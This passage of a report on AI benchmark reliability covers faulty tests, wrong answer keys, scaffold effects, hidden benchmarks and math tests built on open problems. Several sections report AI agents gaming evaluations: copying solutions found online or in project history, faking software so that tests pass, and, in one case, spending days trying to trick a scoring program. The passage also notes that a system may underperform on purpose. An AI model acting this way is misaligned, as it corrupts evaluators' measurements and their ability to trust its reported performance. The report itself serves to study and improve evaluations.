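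Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, so copying may not explain the whole drop in scores. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that losing this help mattered little, at least for that model. Cursor sells coding tools and promotes its own benchmark, which gives it a reason to criticise public ones, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

The amount of cheating also depends on the instructions. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping, and METR thinks that prompts and exact task wording affect the rate. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site. Two evaluators can therefore get different amounts of cheating, and different scores, from the same model even if neither makes a mistake.

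Even without internet access, an agent can get a false pass by changing the environment where its work is tested. Dan and colleagues now save only the agent's changes to the project, apply them to a fresh copy and run the tests there. In a handful of runs, agents that couldn't download a piece of software had faked it, and those runs passed in the agent's own workspace but failed in the fresh copy. A fake inside the submitted changes would still get through, so Dan and colleagues check the submissions for fakes separately.

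### Finding false passes in the records

Testing again is expensive, and evaluators often have only the record of a run. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge to examine the records of 2,385 runs. The judge looks for a shortcut that the test set-up made available, signs that the agent used it, and marks earned as a result. A pass is false if the marking program gives credit for an empty submission, even if the agent never tried to cheat. Opening a file of hidden answers does not make a pass false if the agent ignores them.

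Shao and colleagues measure the damage as

gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

They could calculate it in five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | Source of the extra marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, an agent benchmark | Credit for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, marking | A flaw in the marking process | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | Feedback that revealed too much about the target | 0.835 |
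| A task on finding causes in data | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science, a set of research questions | The agent found the paper with the solution | 0.447 |

In the task on finding causes, a method that used the order of the variables scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without that clue, so almost none of the score came from the ability the task was supposed to test.

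The five cases show how large the inflation can be, but not its typical size. Shao and colleagues could include only cases with a comparable score from an honest attempt. The two EdgeBench cases are problems that its makers found while building it. The Frontier Science figure compares an average of 0.850 for runs that closely followed the source paper with an average of 0.403 for runs that didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so following the paper may not account for the whole gap.

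The rate of false passes also varied widely between benchmarks, with the judge flagging 67% of the runs on Frontier Science and none on five others. Shao and colleagues had selected suspicious runs in advance for several benchmarks, so the percentages for those benchmarks are poor estimates of how common false passes are across all their runs.

A judge that looks for false passes can also make mistakes, by flagging genuine passes or missing false ones. On Frontier Science, Shao and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own labels. It caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so 94% of its flags were right. But about three quarters of the 50 runs were copies. If only one run in ten were a copy and the judge made errors at the same rates, only about a third of its flags would be right. An evaluator who failed every flagged run would then fail more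 genuine solutions than copied ones. The false alarm rate is probably much lower than 2 in 12 on most benchmarks, since the judge flagged none of the 820 runs on the five clean ones.

An easier check for developers is to compare a model's scores across benchmarks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, reports that a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. Poolside was suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and it discovered that the model had been finding reference solutions in the projects' stored history. This check fails if the same shortcut works on several benchmarks, and outsiders rarely see scores from successive stages of training.

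Records are less useful when agents try to deceive the scorer. In August 2026, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting false solutions (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were apparently trying to learn how the scoring worked, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

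### What a failure is worth

In the earlier example of a test that works well, capable systems pass 90% of the time and less capable ones 10%, so a system that fails has a 10% chance of being capable. Now suppose faulty tests reject so many correct solutions that capable systems pass only half the time, while less capable ones still pass 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 50/90, or 0.56, and a system that fails has a 36% chance of being capable.

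A pass loses much less of its value as evidence than a failure does. Its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 5, so a pass raises the probability that the system has the ability to 83%, compared with 90% under good marking. If the faulty tests also reject the less capable systems' few correct solutions at the same rate, a pass is as informative as it is under good marking, and a failure leaves a 35% probability that the system has the ability. A reader can therefore still trust passes on a test with this fault, but should hesitate to conclude from a failure that a system lacks an ability.

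A system may also underperform on purpose, in which case even perfect marking will record a failure that doesn't reflect its ability.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI looked for such faults in the same February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified that found memorised solutions. It examined the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

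In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test loads a function by a name that isn't in the task description, so a solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One task described only one of the three bugs that the original fix had addressed, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

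The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a good model often failed and where faults are most likely. That is still 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. A system that solved everything else would score about 84% unless it guessed or remembered the missing details. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each candidate task, but faulty ones still got through. Some faults are presumably hard to notice until a capable system submits a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

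The February audit recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected the next day. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

For this second audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27% of the public tasks). Five software engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken (34%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks could be broken.

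Three of the four faults that OpenAI describes cause false failures: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, causes false passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, which was the largest disagreement between them. People and agents may be less likely to call a task broken when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

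The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, but only 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The original programmer's solution is the only one that an overly strict test is sure to accept. On such a task, a system that solves the problem its own way may fail while one that copies that solution passes, so a pass can be better evidence of copying than of skill.

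### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Later in 2026, Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark. They changed 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, about two thirds in total. They counted each task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking program or test environment doesn't work properly | 228 | 19 | False failures |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | False failures |
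| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False failures |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | False passes |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The first three rows contain 403 tasks, and the two rows for problems that make a pass too easy contain 56. Solutions to the 403 tasks had not necessarily been marked wrongly, because many of the repairs to the marking program only limited it to the relevant tests, so that an unrelated error or a memory shortage could not fail a correct solution.

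Dan and colleagues checked that a repaired instruction contained everything a system needed by giving it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. They did not rewrite tests to match the instructions, because weakening a test would change what it measures.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that AI auditors had flagged in the last round. They rejected the complaints about 45 of the tasks. More than half of these mistaken complaints were that the instructions gave away the solution, which suggests that the auditors had trouble telling detailed instructions from leaked answers.

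The results indicate that flaws in the benchmark had caused many of the earlier failures. Every system tested before the repair had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four tasks in the repaired benchmark (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested solves 87.2%.

Removing the false failures exposed a different problem, saturation at the top of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 score 99.4% and 99.1%, and their margins of error overlap almost entirely. A reader of the old scores might have thought the leading systems still couldn't do a fifth of the tasks.

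Dan and colleagues also published a subset of 51 hard tasks, which systems from at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. The subset still can't separate the top four systems, and with so few tasks, a score of 88% has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

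### Wrong answer keys

Mathematics problems with a single final answer avoid many of these faults, but the answer key can be wrong. When it is, a system that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, and one that passes has either made the author's mistake or guessed, so the problem cannot separate systems by ability.

Epoch AI's estimates of the errors in FrontierMath rose steeply. In an early analysis, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. It inferred that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42%.

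Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. The early error figure was so low because it counted only errors that somebody had already noticed. Some problems that looked too hard to solve may have had the wrong answer in the key.

The corrections raised scores but left the ranking broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This would be expected if the errors affected all systems alike, as the random marking mistakes did in the earlier example. The errors would matter more to a reader asking whether AI can do research mathematics than to one asking which model does it best.

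When a system can outperform the people who wrote the answer key, a disagreement with the key no longer shows that the system is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) consists of 50 unpublished problems from physicists, and a typical one would take a leading specialist up to about a day. GPT-6-Astra was initially marked wrong on several. When the researchers went back to the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

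Even the remaining failure is debatable. No system solved the problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, but its intended solution depends on a loose reading of some of the terms. The researchers also found that they hadn't fully specified the conventions for two other problems, so they extended the answer key to accept the systems' choices.

This way of correcting a key has its own bias. An evaluator who rechecks only the problems on which the best system disagrees with the key will find errors that lowered that system's score, but not errors that raised it. If Astra and a physicist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the problem. The physicists also used AI tools on some of the problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Chandra and colleagues report no such case, and a few shared errors could hardly explain the wide lead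 over weaker systems, which scored between 21 and 34.

### Answers lost on the way to the marker

Sometimes a system fails because of the software or service through which the evaluator runs it. Most evaluators use a model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. Epoch AI tested several publicly available models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch's chart that the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others.

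The lowest scores mostly reflect lost replies rather than worse answers. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or shortened replies, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how long the model reasons never reached the model, so it performed equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times after an error, then counted any remaining error as a failure. For the scores it publishes, it normally retries until no errors remain, so a careful evaluator would not report a figure as low as 40%. But retrying takes time, and Epoch AI found that providers handle new models worst, which are the models readers most want scores for.

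Similar losses occur with the leading commercial models. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its infrastructure. In Chandra and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 failed one physics problem because it repeatedly hit the output length limit. It solved the problem in a second round, without internet access.

The scaffold can change scores more than the wording of the questions does. On GPQA-Diamond, one model scored between 74% and 80% when Epoch AI varied the prompts and settings, a range that chance could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

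More recent results are mixed. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on their repaired benchmark. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points across scaffolds, but those of a weaker model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so their scores had little room to vary. Scaffolds also affected token use, even when scores barely changed. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another.

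On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the choice of scaffold changed scores enough to confuse comparisons between models. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested OpenAI's models in a scaffold with only a command line and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with the command line, 14 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold. In Codex it scored 52.1%, slightly more than Claude's 51.4% with the command line. A table of each model's best available result could therefore show the two as nearly equal, although GPT-5.4 nano had much better tools.

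Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using developers' own products to find out how much the best systems can do. But a standard scaffold can favour models that happen to work well with it, and a developer's own product makes it hard to tell how much of a high score comes from the model. For a company that plans to use GPT-5.4 nano in Codex, the 52.1% score is the relevant one, because failures caused by a poor scaffold would not occur in its own work.

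## Do hidden or newly written questions keep systems apart?

The leading systems now solve about 99% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, so accurate marking alone did not separate their scores. Evaluators can also hide a test's questions, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them, or keep writing new ones. New questions can also be harder, which matters once the leading systems can solve all the old ones.

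### Training for an unknown test

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator and an AI developer. The evaluator wants AI models to be good at everything that matters to society but has test tasks for only part of it. The developer may know of needs the evaluator has overlooked. The evaluator announces how it will test, the developer trains a model to maximize its expected score, and the evaluator publishes the score.

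Suppose four abilities matter equally, and *x* units of training in an ability produce a score of 10√*x* on it. A developer has 100 units of training to divide among them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test of the first two abilities, the developer puts 50 units into each, and the model scores 71 on the test but averages 35 over all four abilities. If the evaluator will instead test one ability chosen at random, and the developer thinks all four are equally likely, the developer puts 25 units into each. The model's published score is then 50 whichever ability is tested, which is lower than 71, but the model is more useful because its average over all four abilities rises from 35 to 50.

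The evaluator doesn't need tasks for the third and fourth abilities, as long as the developer believes those abilities might be tested. An evaluator can therefore encourage abilities it cannot yet measure. If the developer figures out that the evaluator has tasks for only the first two, it will go back to training for those.

Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator tests one random hidden task, the developer does best by training for the mix of tasks it expects. The resulting loss to society is at most

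4*B* × distance between what the developer expects and what society needs

*B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. The distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one mix of tasks into the other. It is 0.5 if a developer expects only two of four equally important abilities. No loss can exceed *B*, so the formula is informative only when the distance is below 0.25.

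Their result about published tests concerns the worst case. Any fixed test an evaluator publishes could leave out a task that matters a great deal and needs a different model. But the loss could be small if training for the tested abilities also improves the others, as the common factor in benchmark scores suggests it might.

The theory also considers one developer at a time and assumes that the developer's reward is its score. On a leaderboard where only first place earns a reward, a random hidden task can encourage specialisation. Suppose a stronger rival scores 11√*x* and spreads its training evenly, which gives it 55 on every ability. A weaker developer that also spreads its training scores 50 and always loses. If it puts all 100 units into one ability, it scores 100 on that ability and wins one time in four.

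### Noise and leakage

A score on one random task is very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, its average on *k* tasks from a large pool has a standard error of about σ/√*k*, so an evaluator would like to use many tasks. But developers learn from each task they see what the evaluator tends to ask. For an evaluator that reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, Truong and colleagues derive this limit on society's loss:

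loss ≤ 4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + |*F*|)

|*F*| is the number of tasks that could matter, and *kt* is the number the developer has seen. The theorem assumes that the developer's expectations matched society's needs at the start. The fraction is the weight the developer gives to the tasks it has seen, if its original expectations count for as much as |*F*| observed tasks.

Once *kt* exceeds a third of |*F*|, the fraction exceeds a quarter and the limit exceeds *B*. No loss can be larger than *B*, so the formula then guarantees nothing. Truong and colleagues write that the loss tends to 4*B*, but only the limit does. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 possible tasks and a standard deviation of 20 points.

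| Tasks revealed per round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 333 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 33 |
| 100 | 2 points | 3 |

If an evaluator tests monthly, the guarantee can last nearly 28 years, but the scores will be too noisy to use. If the scores are precise, the guarantee lasts three months.

Leakage does little harm if the evaluator's tasks already match society's needs, because developers who learn what the tasks are will train for the right things. It does harm when the test omits tasks that society needs, because developers can then neglect them. Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions with others of the same kind does not fix this. Developers cannot memorise the new answers in advance, but they can still learn what kind of task to expect. The evaluator has to add the missing kinds of task, which it can find, for example,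 by studying users' complaints about failures that its tests did not predict.

Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator knew. When the evaluator didn't correct the mix of tasks, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when more tasks were revealed per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. Real evaluators may be slow to make such corrections. HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers published hundreds a year.

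They also offer a rule of thumb for how many tasks to reveal each round. If the evaluator corrects a share ρ of its mix each round, and ρ|*F*| is large, the best number is about σ√(ρ|*F*|), where |*F*| is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation of scores measured from 0 to 1. With 1,000 tasks, a correction rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.2, the rule gives only two tasks a round, with a standard error of 14 points. The rule gives equal weight to a unit of score variance and a unit of loss from specialisation, but someone choosing between two closely matched systems would care much more about the variance.

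Some noise may even be useful. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who watches a startup's performance reports and can withdraw its money. A startup with poor prospects can pay to make its reports resemble those of a good one. If the investor has frequent chances to withdraw, extremely precise reports are as useless as pure noise, because they would quickly expose a poor startup that didn't imitate a good one, so it imitates almost all the time. The investor does better with moderately noisy reports. Developers who depend on frequently updated leaderboards may face similar pressure to imitate better systems.

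### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for features that keep benchmarks useful for longer. They compared the scores of the top five models on each of 60 text-based benchmarks and calculated a saturation index:

index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two scores are equal, the index is 1. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

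This count depends on an index that, unusually, treats a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to stop very large tests from dominating. On a test of 2,500 questions, scores of 90% and 87% produce an index of 0.80, although the gap is more than three ordinary standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category (there are five). The count can also include benchmarks on which the top models are stuck at low scores, because the index doesn't require high ones.

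The paper's abstract concludes that expert curation makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation, but that keeping test data private does not. The evidence on privacy is very weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, that result would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

The evidence on expert curation is somewhat better. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the groups still differed in age, which complicates the comparison. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with size is partly built into the saturation index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. The age trend alone was modest and not statistically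 significant. About 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

Keeping test questions hidden can prevent scores from rising without a matching rise in ability, but it can't prevent ability from rising. Even strong evidence that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones would therefore not contradict the reason for hiding questions. If every leading model has learned to do a kind of task, they will all get full marks on hidden questions of that kind. Those marks still distinguish them from weaker models, but not from one another. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, and a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery of the task.

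### Fourteen months of FrontierMath

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows that a largely hidden test written by experts can saturate quickly. It began with 50 research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve, and Epoch AI published only two of them.

| Date | Best score | A close competitor |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | |
| Late 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | One problem fewer (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) |
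| January 2026 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| June 2026, revised version | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | About 75% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026, revised version | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | |

The first and last scores come from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), which also reports that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated. The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). Part of the jump from 31% came from Epoch correcting faulty answers before the last two scores.

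Most of the rise must come from models getting better at solving such problems. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, had the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original tier. A model that had memorised those 28 solutions and could solve nothing else would have scored 58%. Anthropic, whose Claude model reached 88%, had no such access. Developers may have trained their models on similar problems, but that training would still have had to teach the models to solve problems they hadn't seen.

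The tier was most useful for only a few months before its problems became too easy for the models, and even in those months it measured differences only roughly. Because it has fewer than 50 problems, Claude Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 has a standard error of about 8 points if the errors are independent. Hiding the questions kept the scores fairly trustworthy, but there were too few questions to separate close competitors.

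### The supply of hard questions

*The Benchmark Ceiling* has a formal model of this process. In it, the variance of the noise in a score is σ²/*V*², where *V* is the benchmark's validity. A benchmark's validity is the sum of what its questions contribute:

contribution = weight × closeness to the frontier × (1 − exposure)

A question does most to separate the leading models when its difficulty matches their ability, much as in item response theory. Exposure measures how much developers know about a question in advance, from 0 if they cannot predict it to 1 if they know it completely.

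A hypothetical test has 60 easy questions at level 1, 30 medium ones at level 2 and 10 hard ones at level 3. In this example, an unexposed question contributes 1 when the leading models are at its level, 0.5 when they are one level away, 0.1 when they are two levels away and 0 beyond that.

| Level of the leading models | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
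| 1 | 60 | 15 | 1 | 76 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 31 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

At level 4, the noise in the score is more than nine times as large as at level 1, even though the questions are the same and none has leaked. If the ten hard questions then leak, validity falls from 8 to 3.

An evaluator can restore validity by adding questions:

next year's validity = (1 − δ) × this year's validity + validity added

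Here δ is the share of validity lost each year, which grows as models improve and questions leak. If an evaluator adds 20 units of validity a year and loses a quarter of the total, validity settles at 80. If models start to improve faster and the annual loss rises to a half, validity settles at 40. Returning to 80 would take 40 new units a year, and each new question would have to be harder than the last.

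The paper assumes that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few experts can write questions that the best models fail. Its evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Among more than 1,000 of these professionals, the premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that harder work costs more, but it doesn't establish how fast the cost rises, and much of the work was not writing benchmark questions.

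METR's time-horizon test has a similar shortage of very long tasks, which helps explain why its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so uncertain. Adding such tasks takes a lot of work, because METR also has to time people on them. If 20 new tasks each lasted 100 hours, timing one person on each would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

### Who may see the questions

Testing a commercial model usually exposes hidden questions to its developer, because evaluators run the model on the developer's computers and have to send every question there. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes this as the main difference from exams for people, who can't remember and pass on a whole exam. A developer that keeps the questions from one run could prepare for the next, even without an answer key.

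Funding a benchmark can give a developer more direct access to its questions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and solutions, except that it would receive only the problems for a planned set of 50. Epoch AI was free to test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI has since said that it should have communicated more transparently.

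This arrangement can be worse for comparing models than a public test, which every developer can prepare for. If only one developer can see the questions, its model may lead for that reason alone. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy testing. In the discussion thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI replied that developers benefit from an uncontaminated test because they want to know how good their models are. A developer's engineers do want to know that, but its marketing staff may prefer a high score.

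The held-out problems give outsiders some evidence, beyond OpenAI's word, on whether its access mattered. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in at least one of two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. If access had made no difference and the two sets were equally hard, about three of the eight would have been held-out problems. Eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, but these results show no sign of one.

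### A public design with hidden content

Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the marking rule and the method for combining marks into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance exam, keeps the live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST likewise kept its face-recognition test data secret, often even after an evaluation had ended, and published detailed results. It tested all vendors' systems on the same data in a standardised environment.

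*The Benchmark Ceiling* reaches a similar conclusion from its formula for validity. Publishing questions that are still in use increases exposure, so validity declines faster. An evaluator becomes more accountable by publishing how it recruits question writers, checks for contamination and decides that a test is saturated, and the paper assumes that this accountability leads to better new questions. The paper also recommends that evaluators be independent of the companies they test.

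Outsiders can't look for mistakes in hidden questions. People who could read the tasks found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and the faulty answers in FrontierMath remained for more than a year although OpenAI and Epoch AI could both see most of them. An evaluator could reduce this problem by giving independent auditors access and publishing retired questions. Hiding the marking rule as well, as Truong and colleagues suggest, seems harder to justify, because readers who don't know what earns a mark can't judge whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

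### Problems that nobody has solved

An evaluator who can't write hard enough questions can use ones that mathematicians have failed to answer. A model can't copy or memorise a solution, because none exists. If the model writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, the evaluator doesn't need an answer key. Anyone with the file can repeat the check.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test made up of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty from the 652 unsolved problems in his catalogue of Erdős's problems. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

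Solving one problem on such a test is strong evidence of ability, but failing one is almost no evidence against it. Suppose a capable system solves 3% of the problems and a less capable one solves 0.1%. The capable system is 30 times as likely to solve a given problem, so one solution raises the probability that a system is capable from 50% to 97%. One failure lowers it only from 50% to 49%. Failing all 68 problems lowers it from 50% to 12%, because the capable system would do that 13% of the time and the less capable one 93% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

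Counting solutions also makes Astra's lead look less certain than it is. If Astra and one other model were equally able, Astra would get both solutions about a quarter of the time. But when Epoch AI ran the same two problems again, Astra solved them in all ten attempts, each for less than $300. The other four models had failed both problems. Repeated attempts can thus separate systems even when they can solve few of the problems, but not the four models that scored zero.

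Astra scored 3% on this test and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the two tests are far apart in difficulty. Some of that gap comes from the budget and from having to write the proof in Lean. Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all its attempts, including later ones with larger budgets, but these attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for its original run. Evaluators need problems of intermediate difficulty to track progress between the two tests.

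In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and wrong answers could lose marks. Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which runs Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with public weights, solved none and cost about $2,000.

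If Astra and the Kimi system were equally able, the chance of a seven-to-none result would be well under one in a hundred, whereas the difference between nine solutions and seven could easily be luck. In May, general benchmarks had put models with public weights only about four months behind the leading closed ones. First Proof's reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than the best model of December 2025, about ten months earlier. The new questions therefore showed a larger gap than older benchmarks had, though only in mathematics and for one system with public weights.

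### What solved problems leave out

AI systems have also solved many famous problems outside any fixed test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to 372 long-standing mathematical problems. Three weeks later it released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. Readers can tell from such results, without a benchmark, that a system is very good at mathematics.

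Such results are less useful for comparing systems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and did not say which ones they failed, so another developer can't tell whether its own system would have done better on the same list. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements often leave out the costs and the amount of human help, so their test gives every model the same problems and budget.

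The first system to solve an open problem may simply be the first one tried on it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after Astra settled an open question in algebra by proving that non-sofic groups exist, two models already on the market proved it too. Google DeepMind found something similar with AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate system that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. According to the Russian report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a much simpler agent also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. The researchers retested only those nine problems, so the results don't show whether the simpler agent could solve any that AlphaProof Nexus had missed.

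A computer check also covers only what is in the Lean file. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settles the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different proof. In a benchmark, a faulty translation of the question into Lean would be more serious, because a system could then earn credit for proving something else. AI wrote the Lean versions of 18 of the 68 Erdős problems, and Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review them.

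Some proofs are also far harder to write in Lean than on paper. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the solution relied on an earlier result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A system could therefore solve a problem and still fail the test.

Open problems also become less useful for testing once they are solved. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026). The training data of future models may include those solutions, so Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves fewer problems to use.

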